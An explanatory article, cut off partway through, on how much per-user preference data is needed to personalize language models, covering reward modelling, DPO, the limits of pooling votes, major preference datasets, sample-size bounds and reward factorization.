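# How much preference data each user must supply to personalize a language model

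## What is an individual preference label, and how does a model learn from it?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbot developers usually finish training such a model on human feedback. People compare answers the model has produced, and further training makes the kind of answer they chose more likely. Personalization applies the same idea to a single user, so that the model answers the way that user likes even where others would like something else. The most direct evidence of what the user likes is the user's own choices between answers. Anyone's choices can help train a general model, but a personalized model needs some from its own user, and each choice takes that user a little time.

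*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people tell a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss," and see the same two replies. One reply expresses hope that their faith will bring them strength, and the other says that healing takes time. A religious user picks the first and a secular user picks the second, and neither has made a mistake.

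Each of those choices is a preference label, which is one person's recorded judgement that one response to a prompt is better than another. A preference pair is the prompt and its two responses, with one marked as preferred. Pairs are a convenient unit for counting labels because people also give feedback in other forms. Picking the best of four answers produces three pairs, and rating all four on a scale produces up to six. Fifty pairs can therefore come from fifty separate comparisons or from rating four answers to each of only nine prompts. A label also covers only the answers shown. If the chatbot had offered two secular replies, neither user's choice could have revealed anything about faith.

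Some disagreements between users are about facts rather than taste. The running example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, comes from PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. A participant asked who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the participant preferred the Ramaphosa answer. Anyone who chose the Zuma answer would have been wrong, and a developer would be right to let the majority overrule them.

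### From labels to scores

A reward model is a model that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score, r(x, y), with higher scores for responses that people prefer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

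If the secular reply scores 2 and the reply about faith scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. Equal scores give 50%.

To build a reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number. They then train it on preference pairs. For each pair, the training procedure computes the probability that the current scores assign to the person's choice, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.31 when the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Training makes small adjustments to the model's parameters over many pairs to reduce the total penalty. The finished reward model can score answers that no person has seen, which makes it useful for the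 next stage, reinforcement learning. In this stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and updates make high-scoring answers more likely. A second penalty, whose strength developers write as β, keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets from labels to a tuned language model without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with a known result about the reinforcement-learning stage: the ideal tuned model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and then rescales. Read backwards, this means that an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two scores,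 so the prompt term cancels and leaves

score difference = β log[π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)],

where π is the language model in training and π₀ the starting model. DPO puts this difference into the same penalty that a reward model would face and adjusts the language model directly. At the outset π and π₀ are identical, so every pair stands at 50%. Each step then raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO is simpler to run than reinforcement learning, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, and with it the assumption that one set of scores will do for everybody.

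### What pooling does to a 51/49 split

A pooled model is trained on everyone's labels together. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a subjective question on which 51% of the audience prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that cannot tell users apart can either always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or give each answer as often as people prefer it, which leaves every user unhappy about half the time.

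Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, prove that a pooled reward model free to fit its data exactly will reproduce the vote share on each pair. For this split, it gives the majority's answer a 51% probability of being preferred, which corresponds to a score difference of ln(51/49), or about 0.04. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that later training can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. The size of this effect depends on β, which developers set to limit drift from the starting model. If the starting model gives both answers equal probability, the tuned model produces the majority's answer 51% of the time with β at 1, 60% with β at 0.1, and 88% with β at 0.02. Some pipelines discard the minority's votes even earlier, by replacing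 each split vote with the majority's choice before training starts.

Pooling preferences produces larger errors for users in the minority. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, imagines 60% of annotators preferring direct answers and 40% preferring answers with caveats. If annotators always choose the style they prefer, a pooled prediction of 60% for direct answers is off by 40 percentage points for the majority and 60 for the minority. With a 90/10 split, the minority's error grows to 90 points. Li and colleagues prove that the smaller group always fares worse, and that the disadvantage increases as the larger group grows.

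With more than two candidate answers, pooling also favours inoffensive ones. Halpern and colleagues describe how, with unlimited labels and no restriction on the scores, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. This is a voting rule called the Borda count. For example, if a bland condolence is added to the two replies about loss, 55 people in 100 might rank the secular reply first, the bland one second and the religious one last, while the other 45 rank the bland one first, the religious one second and the secular one last. Most people prefer the secular reply to the bland one, but the bland reply gets the top score because it wins 72.5% of its comparisons on average, against 55% for the secular reply.

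In real datasets, however, several people rarely judge the same pair. In PRISM each prompt has a single annotator. Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset is unusual in having 2,582 prompts that were each judged by at least ten people. Where prompts lack this overlap, a pooled model has to estimate the vote share from similar prompts. This can help the user slightly, because people with different tastes tend to ask about different things, so the model may pick up some of a user's taste from the question alone.

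A 51/49 split can also come from two different populations. In one, 51% of people always choose A and 49% always choose B. In the other, everybody is close to indifferent and picks A 51 times in 100. Without information about the user's preferences, a system can please the user at most 51% of the time in either population. With that information, by the reasoning of Barreto and colleagues, the maximum rises to 100% in the divided population and stays at 51% in the indifferent one. Pooled labels look the same in both cases, so a developer needs several labels from the same person, and a record of who gave them, to tell the two populations apart.

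One common refinement, which Liu and colleagues describe, multiplies the score difference by a reliability number for each annotator. That copes with careless raters. As long as the number is positive, though, everyone still has the same favourite answer. Personalization needs scores that can reverse from one person to the next, so it adds the user, u, to the score itself:

P(u prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u)))

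For the religious user, the reply about faith might score 2 and the secular reply 0, which gives an 88% chance that the user chooses the reply about faith. For the secular user, the scores are reversed, so the chance is 12%. A reward model that scores replies differently for each user in this way is called a personalized reward model. The only extra data it needs is an anonymous number on each label identifying the person who gave it. DPO can also be personalized. In the method of Li and colleagues, the language model receives a list of numbers representing the user along with the prompt, and training adjusts those numbers and the model together.

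### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

The easiest test of a personalized model is predicting further choices by people whose labels it was trained on. Researchers set aside some of each person's pairs, train on the rest, and count how often the model scores the preferred answer higher in the pairs they set aside. This percentage is called held-out accuracy, and guessing gives 50%.

Predicting the choices of a new user, who contributed nothing to the original training, is harder, and good results on known users do not guarantee good results on new ones. The method of Li and colleagues learns a separate list of numbers for each person in the data but gives every new user the same generic list, so it could predict its known users perfectly and still treat all new ones alike. A fair test has to hold back some users entirely, as well as some of each person's pairs, and then let each held-back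 user supply a few labels.

Generating responses that a user prefers is different from predicting which of two finished responses they prefer. A chatbot has to find a good answer among everything it could write, and a reward model that ranks finished texts well may give poor guidance halfway through a sentence. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between prediction and generation by using personalized reward models to steer a language model word by word. In one test, the model was given the abstract of a researcher's paper and had to write the title the researcher had chosen. Reward models whose accuracy differed by about 20 percentage points led to titles that scored almost the same on word overlap with the real title, between 45.9 and 46.0.

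That result is striking, but the test was narrow. The rejected title in each pair came from another author's paper on a similar subject, and a pooled reward model picked the right one about 85% of the time, so choosing correctly can't have required much knowledge of the author. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined the same question with ordinary chatbot answers. It ranked six general-purpose reward models by accuracy and by the quality of the answers each one picked out of 16 candidates. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.09 on a benchmark built from PRISM and 0.26 on the team's own benchmark, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Six models are too few to distinguish either figure from zero, and a language model, not the users, graded the answers. Still, neither study gives developers grounds to assume that higher accuracy means better results for users.

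In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalization directly by having 530 returning PRISM participants talk to models and compare them blind. Tuning on a participant's own labels brought only a marginal gain over tuning on everyone's. All 530 participants had labels in the training data, so the experiment does not show how well the method would generate responses for new users.

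### Two data costs

A personalized system uses labels in two stages. Many people must first provide labels to build the shared part of the model, which captures the kinds of differences in taste that exist. Then each new user must provide enough labels for the system to work out where that person's tastes fall. Working with PRISM, Rezk and colleagues built the shared part from 1,232 people with about 22 labels each, some 27,000 in all. They then adapted the result to 139 other people with about 15 labels each, some of which they had to reserve for testing.

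The split exists because a separate reward model for each person would have to be learned from that person's labels alone. Even the last layer of a reward model built on LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model, has 4,096 coefficients to fit, and few people will sit through thousands of comparisons. Barreto and colleagues instead learn nearly all the parameters from the shared data and fit only a short list of numbers for each user. After training on 60,829 pairs, they found that 30 more labels were enough to adapt the model well to a new user. A scoring function simulated each user by applying a fixed set of 13 likes and dislikes with perfect consistency. Real people contradict themselves, so 30 labels may well be too few for them.

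A developer collects the shared training set once, but needs individual labels from every user who joins. At 30 labels each, a million users would have to supply 30 million, roughly 500 times the size of that shared training set. Barreto and colleagues note that methods that make it simpler to adapt to a new user generally require more of the shared training beforehand.

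## Should a dataset have more people or more labels from each person?

The shared part of a personalized model has to be learned from other people's labels before any new user arrives. A developer who can afford 10,000 labels could collect one from each of 10,000 people, 100 from each of 100 people, or something in between. The main public datasets differ widely in this respect, partly because few of them were designed for personalization.

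### What the main datasets hold for each person

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and asked each to hold six conversations with chatbots. Two could be about anything, two had to touch on the person's values, and two had to concern something controversial in their community. Participants wrote their own opening prompts. Up to four of the study's 21 language models each replied in about 50 words or fewer, and the participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, writing two replies at each later turn for the participant to rate. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, with 27,172 turns and 68,371 rated replies.

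Four replies with scores of 80, 60, 55 and 20 give six preference pairs, though the developer has to decide whether a gap as small as 60 to 55 reflects a real preference. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models, they set a tie threshold of 5 points. They chose ratings because ratings can be converted to rankings but not the reverse, and they accept that sliders demand more thought and give noisier answers. People may also use the scale differently, so that one person's 70 means the same as another's 50. Pairs avoid this problem because each one compares two scores that the same person gave to replies to the same prompt.

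Converting PRISM's ratings this way yields roughly 60,000 pairs before ties are dropped, or about 40 per person. These pairs provide much less evidence than 40 separate choices would, because some follow from others. Someone who scores A above B and B above C must also score A above C. Four ratings without ties produce six pairs but can be ordered in only 24 ways, while six separate choices between two answers could come out in 64. One careless slider movement can also spoil three pairs at once. All six pairs concern a single prompt, so rating four replies about abortion reveals little about how a participant likes a recipe written.

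Later turns add even less new information, because the conversation tends to stay on its subject, both replies come from the same model, and, as Kirk and colleagues found, the gaps between the scores are narrower. For learning a person's general tastes, the number of conversations (six) is probably a better measure of the evidence than the number of pairs (40). All the pairs from one conversation should also go into either the training data or the test data, because if A against B is used for training and A against C for testing, the test partly measures memory.

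Community Alignment collected more labels from each person than PRISM did. Zhang and colleagues hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who picked the best of four replies at each turn of a conversation lasting two to four turns. Some opening prompts came from a fixed list, and annotators wrote the others. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and made 67 picks, compared with 6 conversations and 19 rated turns in PRISM. The dataset's reported total of 233,319 comparisons counts each pick once. Each pick ranks one reply above three others, so the dataset contains about 700,000 pairs, or about 200 for the median annotator, but here too the pairs overlap. A pick from four replies has four possible outcomes, while three separate choices between two replies would have eight, and it doesn't show how the annotator would rank the other three replies.

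The paper also reports on a separate survey of 15,000 people, which measured how widely tastes vary within a country. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the same five countries. Each respondent saw 20 prompts from a list of 60 and chose among four fixed answers. These respondents did not supply the dataset's 233,319 comparisons.

Chatbot Arena is at the other end of the range, with many users and few votes from each. It is a public website where a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) explain in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* that the site was free and required no registration. They count 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users in the early public release, about 2.5 each. LMSYS (2023), the research organization that ran the site, collected the votes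 in that release between April and June 2023 and attached an anonymized user ID to each. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users by January 2024, which is roughly seven times as many users but still fewer than three votes each on average.

Even the count of users is approximate. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied a later log of 1.8 million Arena votes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. They note that the voter ID comes from the visitor's network address, so colleagues who share an office connection may be counted as one voter, and someone who votes from both home and work may be counted as two. About a fifth of all votes were "both are bad", which produces no preference pair.

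Chen and colleagues also found that, among the same voter IDs followed over time, the share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged models rose by 1.9 percentage points a month. Votes that picked one answer over the other were steadier, with no trend in the stronger model's share of them in 2024. When labels are collected from the same person over a long period, comparisons are therefore likely to remain usable for longer than absolute verdicts such as "both are bad".

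An older Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness has far more labels per person than any of these. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, an average of nearly 1,500 each. But the public data do not record which annotator made each comparison, so nobody can use them to learn an individual's preferences.

Simulation removes the trade-off between more people and more labels per person, because a simulated user can answer any number of questions. For *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) collected 10,402 prompts with eight answers each and scored every answer with ten existing reward models. Each simulated user has ten weights that add up to 1, one for each reward model, and the user's score for an answer is the weighted sum of the models' scores. The team generated 10,000 users with 50 preference pairs each, and another 1,000 users for testing.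 The users' preferences varied enough that, in a population of 1,000, the most popular answer won a majority on only about half of the prompts.

Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their users faithfully represent real people. Two features of the design probably make the task easier than it would be with real users. First, each pair compares the user's favourite of the eight answers with their least favourite, so close calls are rare. Second, every user's taste is a mixture of the same ten components. Once the training users cover all ten, another thousand users would mix them in new proportions but add no new kind of preference. Real populations may have preferences outside such a fixed set, so experiments on PersonalLLM could understate how many people a developer needs.

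| Dataset | People | Judgements per person | Preference pairs per person | Real or simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 rated turns (median) | about 40 (mean) | Real |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 picks from four (median) | about 200 (median) | Real |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 release | 13,383 | 2.5 votes (mean) | 2 or fewer (mean) | Real |
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | 115 | about 1,470 (mean), annotator not recorded | about 1,470 (mean) | Real |
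| PersonalLLM, historical users | 10,000 | 50 | 50 | Simulated |

### A bound on the error from having too few people

Barreto and colleagues worked out how the split between people and labels affects what a developer can learn. Take any one reward model, and let its loss on a label be a number between 0 and 1 that grows as the model assigns less probability to the choice the person made. A developer recruits m people at random from the eventual users, and each gives n labels on randomly drawn prompts of their own. The training loss is the average over all m × n labels. What the developer cares about is the true loss, the average over every user and every prompt. Their Proposition 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the two losses is at most

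(1 / 3m) × [ g + √( g² + 18 g m (W/n + B) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ).

W is the variance of the loss across one person's labels, averaged over people. B is the variance of people's average losses. B is large when a model suits some users much better than others, as when a pooled model fits the majority but not the minority.

The proof begins by averaging each person's n losses into one number. Two labels from the same person are related, but the m averages are independent because the developer picked the people independently. Each average has variance W/n + B. Extra labels from each person shrink W/n, since one unusually hard prompt affects an average of a hundred losses less than an average of three. They don't change B, because more labels don't make a person's tastes any less unusual. Bernstein's inequality, a standard result on how far an average of bounded, independent numbers can stray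 from its expected value, then gives the formula.

Suppose, for illustration, that the budget is 10,000 labels, W is 0.04, B is 0.01, and the developer wants 95% confidence, so g = ln 40, or about 3.69. With 10,000 people giving one label each, W/n + B is 0.05 and the bound is 0.0062. With 1,000 people giving 10 labels each, the bound is 0.011. With 100 people giving 100 labels each, W/n + B falls to 0.0104, but m falls much further, so the bound is 0.043, about seven times as large as with 10,000 people.

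Suppose the developer with 100 people can afford another 10,000 labels. Collecting 100 more from each person lowers the bound only from 0.0426 to 0.0424, and even an infinite number of labels from those people would leave it at 0.042. Collecting the 10,000 labels from 100 new people instead lowers it to 0.027.

Part of the sevenfold gap comes from the method of proof. If everybody had the same average loss, with B at zero and W at 0.05, it would make no difference how a developer divided 10,000 labels among people, yet the formula would still give 0.026 for 100 people and 0.0062 for 10,000. Ordinary standard errors are a fairer comparison. With the original variances, they are 0.0102 for 100 people and 0.0022 for 10,000, a ratio of about 4.6. At that ratio, 10,000 labels from 100 people estimate the average loss about as precisely as single labels from 480 people. The ratio would fall to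 2.7 if W were 0.15, because more of the error would then come from variation within each person, which extra labels from the same person average out.

With W and B as in the example, the same formula gives a bound of 0.0050 for Community Alignment's 233,319 picks and 0.0039 for Chatbot Arena's 33,000 votes. Arena's bound is smaller, even with a seventh of the data, because Arena has nearly four times as many people. This comparison treats both groups as random samples of the same users, which they are not.

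A developer also has to use the data to choose a model, and a flexible enough model can fit its training labels by luck. Barreto and colleagues' Proposition 2 accounts for this by replacing g with ln(2N/δ), where N is roughly the number of meaningfully different models under consideration. The logarithm grows slowly, so going from one candidate model to a million raises g only from 3.7 to 17.5. Personalized models form a larger set than pooled ones, so if all users agreed, personalization would only increase the amount of data needed. Where users disagree, the best personalized model has a lower true loss than the best pooled one, and that gain can outweigh the need for more data.

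### Do the experiments agree?

Barreto and colleagues tested their theory with the simulated raters mentioned earlier, who like or dislike features of a text such as its length or number of adverbs. They varied how many of these raters ranked the training pairs, then adapted the model to 500 other simulated users with a few labels from each. Accuracy on the new users rose with the number of training raters, as the bound predicts.

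They also varied how much the raters had in common. When nearly all raters liked the same features, a pooled model did well. As tastes diverged, its accuracy fell, while the personalized model's accuracy barely dropped, provided it had learned at least 32 shared scoring functions. With 10 labels from each new user, the personalized model predicted about 70% of choices correctly. Refitting only the last layer of a finished pooled model to the same 10 labels did not improve it, apparently because training without rater IDs had lost too much information about individual differences for a few labels to recover. Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the 10 labels in their prompts.

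The personalized model also worked for choosing among finished answers. After adapting to 30 labels, it picked the answer it rated highest from up to 40 candidates for each prompt. The simulated users preferred its picks to the pooled model's, by a margin that grew with the number of candidates.

The raters in these tests never contradict themselves, so the team also ran a version that used reward models, trained by other developers on human preferences, as the users. It used eight reward models for one set of prompts and ten for PersonalLLM's. Each served in turn as the new user, with 50 labels for adaptation, while the others served as training raters. The personalized model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases. However, the team had kept only pairs on which at least three raters disagreed with the majority. The result therefore applies to questions that divide people, and the gain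 would presumably be smaller on an ordinary mix of prompts.

PRISM offers some evidence from real people. Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 participants from their US and UK samples and identified which of the 21 models each group rated highest on average. A smaller group's favourite was more likely to be a model that the wider population rated poorly. Larger groups also supplied more ratings, though, so the comparison does not separate the value of more people from the value of more labels.

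Who the people are matters as well as how many there are. In the US sample, the models chosen by groups of 100 men served the whole population less well than those chosen by mixed groups of the same size. The models chosen by groups of 100 white participants served the whole population slightly better than the mixed groups' choices, but served everyone who was not white worse. The bound assumes that the developer draws people at random from the eventual users. If the recruits come from somewhere else, adding more of them gives a more precise estimate of the wrong average. For example, Chatbot Arena's visitors asked mostly about coding and similar tasks, and GPT models ranked significantly higher with them than with PRISM's participants.

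### What a single label leaves out

For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest when each rater supplies one label (n = 1), so Barreto and colleagues suggest sampling as many raters as there are labels, where feasible. Taken literally, this would be poor advice for anyone building a personalized model, because the bound concerns a model's average loss over the population, and a developer can estimate an average very well without knowing anything about the individuals in it.

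Someone who gives only one label might prefer a short, warm answer without caveats to a long, formal one with several. The choice might reflect a taste for brevity, warmth or directness, and the developer can't tell which from one label. The developer can learn how popular each quality is by collecting one label from each of thousands of people. But the shared part of a personalized model is supposed to capture how tastes vary and which ones go together, such as whether people who like short answers also dislike caveats. Learning that takes at least two labels from the same person. This is also why, in the 51/49 split, it was impossible to distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one with one vote per person.

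The theory requires several labels from each person. To apply their result to new users, Barreto and colleagues treat adaptation as part of the model. Each time the model has to predict a label, it first receives a small set of other labels from the same user. "One label per person" therefore means one label to predict plus, say, 30 to adapt on, so a budget of 10,000 labels covers about 320 people.

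To test whether personalization worked for a particular person, a developer needs additional labels from that person. If a model's true accuracy for someone is 70%, a test on 10 independent pairs will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. Averages over many users are far more stable, but they can hide a group for whom the model does badly. The median annotator in Community Alignment made enough picks to use 30 for adaptation and 37 for testing. The median PRISM participant rated 19 turns, which is too few for that split, and the typical Arena visitor left too few votes for either purpose.

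A sensible compromise would be to collect a few dozen labels from each of as many people as the budget allows. A developer could also use a large set of one-off votes to teach the model what makes an answer good for almost anyone, and a smaller set with many labels per person to teach it how people differ. Recruiting adds costs, because every new annotator needs instructions and perhaps training, so it makes sense to collect somewhat more labels per person than the bound alone would imply.

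### Repeating the same comparison

A theoretical result from October 2026 shows that one label per person can be too few even when the goal is not personalization. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, consider a developer who wants to rank language models by their average benefit to users. Each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each model on each task. Users choose between two models according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in benefit multiplied by a known constant β, which sets how reliably they pick the better one. Gölz and colleagues had already shown that with one comparison per user, the developer may be unable to identify the model with the highest average benefit, however many users take part.

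For example, suppose β is 5, 70% of users get 0.3 more from model A, and the other 30% get 0.9 more from model B. On average, B is better by 0.06. But the first group chooses A 82% of the time and the second group chooses it 1% of the time, so A wins 57.6% of all comparisons. A also wins 57.6% of comparisons in a population where every user gets 0.061 more from A. One vote per person doesn't measure how strongly each person prefers a model, so no number of voters would distinguish the two populations, even though the better model is B in the first and A in the second.

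Asking each person the same question twice distinguishes the two populations. In the first, 78% of users would give the same answer both times, compared with 51% in the second. Consistency indicates how strong a preference is because, under the Bradley–Terry model, people change their answers more often when they value the two responses almost equally.

Aiyer and Shao then ask how many repeats per user and task a developer needs, which depends on Δ, the smallest gap in average benefit between any two models in the ranking. The obvious method uses more repeats than necessary. It estimates each user's difference from their repeated votes, keeps the estimate within the possible range of −1 to 1, and averages over users. For a user whose true difference is 1, the estimate can be too low but never too high, and averaging over more users does not remove that bias. With this method, the number of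 repeats must grow at least as fast as 1/Δ², so a gap one tenth the size needs about 100 times as many.

A small change to the estimate fixes most of the problem. If A wins k of a user's d comparisons, the new estimate of the difference is (1/β) × (H(k) − H(d − k)), where H(k) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) is 0. The bias of this estimate shrinks exponentially as d grows, so the number of repeats only has to grow in proportion to log(1/Δ). Reducing the gap Δ from 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubles it. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this logarithmic growth in the worst case. They also give a randomized method that usually stops early, which reduces the average number of repeats per user and task to a constant, though a few users still have to answer many times.

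Each user may still need to make many comparisons, even though the number grows slowly. In the example with 70% and 30%, the improved estimate identifies the right model only once each user has made 24 comparisons. Repeated comparisons also don't remove the need for more people, since the number of users and tasks must still grow at least as fast as 1/Δ².

This result is consistent with Barreto and colleagues' bound, which favours one label per person, because the two have different targets. Predicting how people will vote requires only vote shares, which can be estimated efficiently from single votes by many people. Ranking models by benefit also requires knowing how strong preferences are, so the same person has to answer more than once.

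It is uncertain how well the result applies to real annotators. The theory treats repeated votes as independent, but someone who sees the same two answers again will probably remember their earlier choice. A developer could have both models write new answers each time, but then a changed vote could reflect either the new answers or the person's hesitation. None of the protocols described above deliberately repeats comparisons. Community Alignment includes prompts that at least ten people judged, but those judgments show how people differ from one another, not how firmly each person holds a preference.

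Aiyer and Shao also assume nothing about how a user's preferences on one task relate to the same user's preferences on another. This makes their guarantee very general, but it also means they need the same comparison repeated many times. In practice, a person's preferences are often similar across tasks. Someone who picks the shorter answer on 20 different prompts has shown a strong preference for short answers without seeing the same pair twice, but a reward model can use that evidence only if it can detect what the 20 choices have in common.

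## How does shared structure reduce the number of labels a new user must give?

Other people's labels can supply what those 20 choices have in common. If earlier users have already shown that answers differ in length and that tastes in length vary, a new user's choices only have to reveal which way this user leans. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, built a method called PReF on this idea. It models a user's reward as a weighted sum of J base reward functions:

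r(x, y, u) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_J φ_J(x, y)

Each base function φ scores a response y to a prompt x, and all users share the same functions. Only the weights, w₁ to w_J, are specific to user u. A positive weight means that the user likes whatever the function measures, a negative weight means that the user dislikes it, and zero means that the user doesn't care. Splitting a reward in this way is called reward factorization. Barreto and colleagues arrived at the same formula at about the same time, as did *LoRe* (2025).

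Suppose J is 6, and answers A and B differ by 0.6, 0.4, −0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.3 on the six functions. For a user with weights 1.2, −0.5, 0, 0.8, 0 and 0.3, the score difference is 0.72 − 0.20 + 0 + 0.40 + 0 − 0.09 = 0.83, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 70% chance of preferring A. A user with the same weights but opposite signs has a 70% chance of preferring B. Once the functions exist, a system has to learn only six weights for each new user. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each user, each model needed more than 500 labels from that user to reach full performance.

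### Learning the functions, then the weights

PReF learns its functions from many users' labels on the same preference pairs. These labels form a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair, where a cell is 1 if the user preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. The model computes the probability that a cell is 1 from J weights for the user and J numbers for the pair. Each of the pair's numbers is the difference between its two responses' values on one function. Training has to estimate the weights and the differences from this table.

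If either the functions or the weights were known, finding the other would be fairly easy. Finding both together is unstable because the model multiplies one unknown by another. Doubling every function and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged, as does replacing two functions with their sum and difference and adjusting the weights to match. Training makes small improvements from a random starting point, so it can settle on a poor solution even when a much better one exists. It can also drift towards very large weights or functions, which Shenfeld and colleagues found made later predictions worse.

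PReF avoids the random start by using singular value decomposition, a standard technique that rewrites a table as a sum of simple patterns, strongest first. Each pattern has one number per user and one per pair, and multiplying a user's number by a pair's number gives the pattern's contribution to that cell. One pattern might be that almost everyone prefers the politer response, and another that half the users prefer the shorter response and half the longer one. PReF keeps the J strongest patterns and trains a small language model to reproduce each pair's numbers from the text. It then adjusts the functions and the weights together to maximize the probability of the observed labels, with a penalty on the squared size of the weights to stop them growing. Over ten training runs, results varied much more without the decomposition as a starting point, especially for new users. Dropping the penalty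 also made results less stable.

When a new user arrives, the functions stay fixed. The system looks for the weights that maximize

(sum of the log probabilities of the user's choices) − (β/2) × (w₁² + … + w_J²).

This is regularized logistic regression, which has a single best solution that a computer finds almost instantly. β sets the strength of the penalty on large weights and is unrelated to the β of reinforcement learning. The penalty matters most when labels are few. With six weights and ten labels, some set of weights reproduces all ten choices about 75% of the time, even if the user chooses by coin flip. With 24 such labels, this happens only about 0.5% of the time. When a perfect fit exists, regression without a penalty has no finite solution, because doubling the weights always makes the observed choices more probable under the model.

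### How much ten, 24 or 100 labels reveal about six weights

Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown number. Information from separate labels adds up, and the standard deviation of a good estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. If a user prefers A with probability p, one comparison carries

p(1 − p) × (length of the feature difference)²

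units of information. The feature difference is the list of J differences between the two answers, and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example above the length is almost exactly 1 and p is 0.70, so the label carries 0.21 units. The most that a comparison of unit length can carry is 1/4, when the user is equally likely to choose either answer. If the user would choose A 95% of the time, the label carries less than 0.05, since everyone could have guessed the choice.

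Each comparison gives information about only one direction, the mixture of the six functions on which A and B differ. A label on two answers that differ only in length gives no information about the user's preference for humour. In the best case, the n comparisons are split evenly among six independent directions and each comparison provides the full 1/4 unit of information. Each direction then receives n/24 units, and the estimate along it has a standard deviation of √(24/n).

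A system can also use what it knows about other users. Suppose that weights across the population average zero in every direction, with a standard deviation of 1. This prior knowledge provides one unit of information per direction before the new user gives any labels, and it reduces the standard deviation of the error in each direction after n labels to 1/√(1 + n/24). PReF's penalty has the same effect, because it is equivalent to assuming a population variance of 1/β.

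| Labels | Standard deviation, labels alone | Standard deviation, with prior | New pairs ranked the way the user leans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no estimate | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.55 | 0.84 | 68% |
| 24 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 85% |

The last column assumes that the system uses the prior and that new pairs also have feature differences of unit length. With ten labels and no prior, the uncertainty about a user is larger than the differences between users, so an estimate from the labels alone is worse than assuming the user is average. The prior makes those ten labels useful, but it makes little difference by 100 labels.

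Held-out accuracy would be lower than the figures in the last column, because people often choose against their own slight preferences. In this population, predictions from the exact weights would match only about 67% of individual choices, and predictions from weights estimated with 24 labels would match about 62%. A model with accuracy in the low sixties can therefore have learned most of what is predictable about a user's choices.

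In the best case, labels alone bring the standard deviation down to 1 after 4J comparisons, where J is the number of functions. That is 24 comparisons for six functions, 48 for twelve, and 16,384 for the 4,096 coefficients in the last layer of a LLaMA 7B reward model. Real comparisons are less informative than this. Comparing two answers that differ half as much provides at most a quarter of the information, and randomly chosen pairs tend to cover some directions many times and others hardly at all. PReF is designed to avoid this waste by selecting the pairs for which its current estimate is least certain.

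### What careless answers cost

The Bradley–Terry model already allows for people who waver between similar answers. It doesn't allow for a slip that has nothing to do with the answers, such as clicking the wrong button or choosing without reading. Suppose that a user's recorded choice is the opposite of the intended one with probability e. The chance of recording A is then

q = e + (1 − 2e)p.

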